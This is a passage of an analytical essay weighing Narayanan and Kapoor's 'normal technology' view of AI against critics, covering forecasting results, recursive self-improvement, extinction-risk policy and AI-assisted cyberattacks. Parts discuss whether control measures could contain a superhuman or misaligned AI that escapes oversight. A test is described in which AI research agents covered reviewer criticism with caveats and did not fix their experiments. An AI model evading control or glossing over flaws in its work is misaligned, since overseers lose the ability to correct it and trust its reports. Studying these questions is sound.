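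The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is near human level, partly because they give people time to find something better, but doubts that they would work against a much stronger system. It compares the problem to espionage. Ordinary computer security keeps out ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are secretly working for the enemy, a problem that better passwords would not solve.

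They also doubt that organisations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions. The episode is good evidence that a large company will skip obvious tests. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will show up before an AI controls anything vital.

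The espionage objection depends on AI becoming far more capable than the people and tools that oversee it. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control therefore depends heavily on their claim about human ability. Layers of control will probably work if trained people with good tools can keep up with AI, but if they cannot, success with today's systems is weak evidence that control will work on later ones. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow diffusion and still be unsure whether people can keep up. They acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate.

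### Bottlenecks outside the AI

The AI Futures Project sees recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement. In 2025 its members expected AI to start improving itself this way within two to ten years, and to become so capable as a result that arguments about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted only a gradual increase in the automation of AI research. The project's members replied that their own model is gradual too, in the way that the face of Mount Everest is, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

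Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI could not remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a starting point and ask whether testing could go faster, for instance through computer simulation.

The critics expect a superintelligence to help with that as well, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, which makes the prediction about persuasion more important than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers asked too little of the subjects in earlier experiments. Some asked people only whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Researchers would struggle to run a better experiment ethically, since they would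 have to try to get people to harm themselves. Even if the prediction is right, a superintelligence might still persuade people to remove the bottlenecks, since a politician who approves faster drug trials need not be acting against their own interests.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This claim is narrower than the guide's, in which the framework was supposed to hold even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

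### Can AI forecast better than people?

The forecasting prediction is the easiest part of the thesis to check, and AI has come close to refuting it. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. This was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A month earlier, de Neufville had cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

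Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places in the summer but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

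A third comparison supports the same conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

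Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and a tie does not contradict that. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that the two sides are equal. The questions range well beyond geopolitics. A typical one from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are often the ones a government most wants answered, and Alexander reports that AI was still thought to be worse at them than top superforecasters.

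Still, the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, and the reason they are so good counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasting differs from chess because large amounts of computation give no decisive advantage. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting AI, doubted a year earlier that the technology could compete but now considers speed its main advantage. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take de Neufville a week. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they have no time for such research.

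If AI does clearly outperform humans, that would show that human performance is not a limit in one of the areas where Narayanan and Kapoor most expected it to be. Even their critics thought they had chosen this example well. But the result would not show that AI could escape human control.

### More code, fewer extra products

Recent evidence from software supports the idea, suggested by the normal technology thesis, that bottlenecks offset much of what AI adds. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan (2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making software, and people have limited time to find and try new programs.

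A rise of 30% is still substantial, and the result cannot show how long the gap will last. Factory owners also gained little from electricity at first, but a great deal once they had reorganised. The AI Futures Project would expect some lag too, at least until AI could do the rest of the work. The study also does not test the critics' main concern, because an AI company that uses its code to build a better model does not have to wait for the public to download anything.

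### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evidence about recursive self-improvement is mixed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

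According to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, though, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two companies may be in different positions, and they did not use the same measure. Neither result shows whether each improvement makes the next one come faster, which a runaway loop would require.

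Narayanan and Kapoor helped to run their own test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The test used the research questions from two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each question went to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and access to computing power for experiments. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

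They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about the research itself. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats when they needed to rethink the experiments. They left more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures.

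Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this test and others like it used older models than most of the work the survey covers. The failures may not last. The AI reviewers spotted many of the problems the human experts raised, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could help developers train better research agents quickly. They could not tell whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because the test included only bad papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

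The rejected papers and METR's estimate are compatible. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where an AI can try many things and check which one works. The agents failed at deciding what to try, what would count as an answer and when to start again. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not clearly belong to either kind of work, since a computer can check a proof but finding one may take much originality. How close AI companies are to a self-improving loop depends partly on how much of their progress comes from each kind, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

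## What should governments do without a reliable number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to ignore extinction probabilities and to reject policies that look compelling only if extinction is an urgent danger. The policy they name is restricting AI development. The second recommendation does not follow from the unreliability of the numbers, because a government without a reliable number might still restrict AI as a precaution. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need further premises, most of which are about politics rather than forecasting.

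### Justifying restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that because people have to obey laws, a liberal state must justify limits on freedom to those it restricts, on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet. Their example of such a limit is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to run and modify. Companies and researchers that benefit from these open models would have to give them up because of a danger that many of them do not believe in.

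In their 2025 essay for Knight Columbia, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the fight over California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some opponents were companies with money at stake, and others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many in the second group objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority. This impression doesn't come from a survey, but it suggests that restrictions based on disputed forecasts will be hard to pass.

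The principle can't rule out every restriction, because the people whom a law restricts are not the only ones with something to lose. A parent who believes an AI company is risking their child's life can reasonably reject that risk too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour rules that would make developers more transparent and make companies report harmful incidents, and those rules also limit freedom, if mildly. Their principle is still a good reason to demand better evidence for more burdensome restrictions.

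Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions. In their view, these advocates must defend the high risk estimates they cite, including against the charge of upward bias. Narayanan and Kapoor would want equally strict scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to justify restrictions. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thought the phrase "normal technology" was useful for the same reason, as a reminder that people who predict something unprecedented are the ones making the exceptional claim.

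Commenting on the 2024 essay, Aryeh Englander questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" if nobody can forecast extinction. Englander agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also do some good if the risk is high.

Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions explains why someone who wants a ban has to do more than quote a 10% probability of extinction. But it doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a ban would make extinction more likely, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They could drop that prediction and still oppose restrictions on the ground that nobody has justified them.

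Narayanan and Kapoor also implied a number of their own when they called Lina Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. That would put a techno-optimist's figure near 0.015%, or roughly 1 in 6,700. The remark was an aside about the label "techno-optimist", and it doesn't commit them to any estimate of the risk. But someone who thinks these numbers carry no information has little reason to set the cutoff there rather than at 1% or one in a million.

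### What a guessed 1% can justify

People who want to act on a probability often use cost-benefit analysis. They assign each possible outcome a value, or utility, and multiply it by the outcome's probability. They then add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the highest total, or expected utility. A 10% chance of a loss therefore counts the same as a certain loss one-tenth the size.

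About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing everyone counts as 80 million expected deaths. Suppose a government could cut that risk by a tenth by halting some AI research, but the halt would delay new medicines and do harm equivalent to a million deaths. The halt would prevent 8 million expected deaths, eight times the harm from the delay. But if the probability of extinction is 0.01%, the halt would prevent only 80,000 expected deaths and do far more harm than good. The halt does more good than harm only if the probability is above 0.125%. Some serious forecasters give estimates far above that, and others give estimates close to zero.

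Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments could settle a major policy question with a guess. Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, they point out, the expected harm from a 1% chance is so large that a government could use it to justify stopping AI development altogether.

The other figures in the calculation are guesses too. If the halt raised the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it, the same 1% estimate would imply 8 million more expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that nobody knows even the direction of some of these effects. Another commenter on the 2024 essay noted that p(doom) does not measure how much any policy would change the risk. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

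The calculation becomes stranger when it includes future generations. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so the size of the probability doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern when people count everyone who might ever live, including simulated people. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it would count as 100 million deaths, more than a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today. Preventing extinction would always come first, however weak the evidence for the danger.

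The comparison to Pascal's wager is fair to the argument that infinite stakes justify acting on even a tiny probability, but many people who want restrictions don't use that argument. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, which is high enough to worry about without assuming infinite stakes. Engineers design dams and reactors against accidents much less likely than 1%, also without that assumption.

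Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can deserve different responses, depending on how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable people disagree. Engineers can support their figures with data and models, but extinction forecasts rest on weak evidence, and reasonable people disagree widely about them. That gives governments good reason to look for more evidence and to prefer steps they can reverse, but not to act as if the probability were zero.

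### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in a category separate from other dangers. In this scenario, a powerful AI pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the asteroid YR4 as an example of a speculative risk, and nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. Further measurements resolved the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, however, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more observation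 is unlikely to remove it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction between AI and nuclear war is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years is not enough for a forecast, because it would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television. Unknown facts could also be decisive in both cases, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

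The Project concedes that AI is the harder case. On Metaculus, the 75th percentile forecast for the asteroid was 2.5 times the 25th, while among the AI experts in the 2022 extinction tournament the ratio was 48. The asteroid is still a poor guide to AI, because astronomers could settle the question years before 2032 by continuing to look. It is unclear what observation would show that the risk of misalignment is zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor open their 2024 essay by admitting that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

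The Project's second objection is that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided opinion on COVID-19 into two schools. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan and rightly expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" distrusted such models and noted that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. According to the Project, people who demanded proof that the virus would spread as easily elsewhere were treating their uncertainty as evidence of safety.

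COVID-19 is a single case, picked with hindsight. The Project anticipates this complaint by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it only wants people to use their best judgement instead of waiting for certainty. The growthers also had rapidly rising public case counts, and nobody has a comparable count for loss of control over AI. The example is a strong argument against waiting for proof, but it helps little in deciding which freedoms to limit in the meantime. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more research on AI's risks and for defences that would work against a misaligned AI as well as against criminals. The Project infers from the essay that governments should ignore speculative risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor never say this.

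### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor call those defences resilience. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who may build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on open releases. They would judge both by robustness, meaning that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

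Phishing shows why Narayanan and Kapoor want defences outside the AI model. An attacker searches social media for a company's employees, asks a model to write one of them a persuasive email, and uses the password the employee gives away. The model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. If developers train it to refuse such requests, they will either block honest users or miss attackers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

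Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. AI might make the relevant information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that the experts find the gaps before attackers do. These measures would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

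Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could make things worse. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could expose all their customers, just as worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety research needs. Defenders would lose useful tools, while determined governments would train their own models. Countries that counted on restrictions might neglect other protections and be badly exposed when a powerful model leaked.

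These arguments give some support to the prediction that Englander questioned, at least for threats from criminals and terrorists. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience policies could increase the danger from an AI that escapes human control. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them, which include funding research, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers, to help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes promoting open models, which they say could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend that group too, and want governments to be ready to change course.

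Changing course would be difficult, because nobody can recall a model that people all over the world have downloaded. Open models therefore do badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's own test of robustness. A government could leave out this group of policies and adopt the other three, which would largely meet Englander's request for policies that also help if the risk is high.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

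The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their view of the risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) strongly praised their normal technology essay and agreed that the economy looked normal so far. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, were gaining jobs and pay. "But what if it's wrong?" he asked. If AI learned to improve itself, it might quickly develop dangerous abilities and give one country a lasting advantage. He quoted a 60% chance of AI reaching self-improvement by 2028, which is also a subjective probability, from Jack Clark, a very influential co-founder of Anthropic.

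Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took Thompson to be endorsing "extraordinary" government action, such as preventing companies from selling dangerous products, and complained that Thompson had not defined the term. They proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it responds to harm that people expect and not to harm that anyone has demonstrated.
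- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders.

An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

In the same essay, they conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The meetings, training and reorganisation that delay AI's effects on jobs do not slow down a criminal. The case for calm about misuse therefore has to depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

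Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about that balance because of what happened with earlier bug-finding software. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. The transition to a networked world was still painful, with fifteen-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

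Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation would offer protection for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the leading models within months. They would use any months gained to strengthen defences. For that reason they can accept voluntary testing before release, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Their 2026 position is more open to restrictions than their 2024 advice, which opposed any restriction on AI development.

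Narayanan and Kapoor also ask advocates of stronger controls to say where they would stop. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at all this. By contrast, a president can restrict a company almost at once. Anyone choosing between resilience and nonproliferation has to compare how governments are likely to carry out each, and they may do both poorly. Ohm, who is broadly sympathetic, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and would rather confront the concentration of power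 and profit in a few technology companies.

### Two withdrawn models

When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that reply, an executive order on testing AI models was only a rumour. President Trump issued it in June 2026. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

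On 12 June the administration nevertheless forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then OpenAI was waiting for approval to release GPT-5.6. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such reviews but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress describes the framework as voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration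 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

The withdrawal had at least two, and probably all three, of the marks that Kapoor and Narayanan had listed. The government restricted a developer rather than an attacker, used executive power, and seems to have acted because it feared harm. But people who favour restrictions also disliked the episode. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system arbitrary, while agreeing with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The episode is good evidence against improvised controls, but much weaker evidence about a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal.

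It also had little to do with p(doom). The executive order was about cybersecurity and the Commerce Department's review was about national security, so a government that ignored every extinction forecast could have done the same.

### Attacks by AI agents

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence so far on whether resilience works. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026 and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that to change, because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

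Two months later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers take software security testers built to probe their clients' systems and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The AI agents search quickly and exhaustively, but they are noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. They were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

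Kapoor and Narayanan can draw a lot of support from this, because familiar defences still work and withdrawing two leading models would not have stopped people who were using cheap open ones. An advocate of nonproliferation could answer that governments should therefore restrict open models too. The finding about good practice is also less reassuring than it sounds, since the victims could have followed the same advice before AI agents arrived and evidently had not. Those agents can now take minutes to find a forgotten password key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

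In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting AI's cyber abilities would be counterproductive unless the balance shifted towards attackers. Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC followed its earlier warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

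A small hospital may be unable to follow this advice about resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. If defenders keep falling behind, Kapoor and Narayanan's own reasoning would support giving defenders the strongest models before everyone else.
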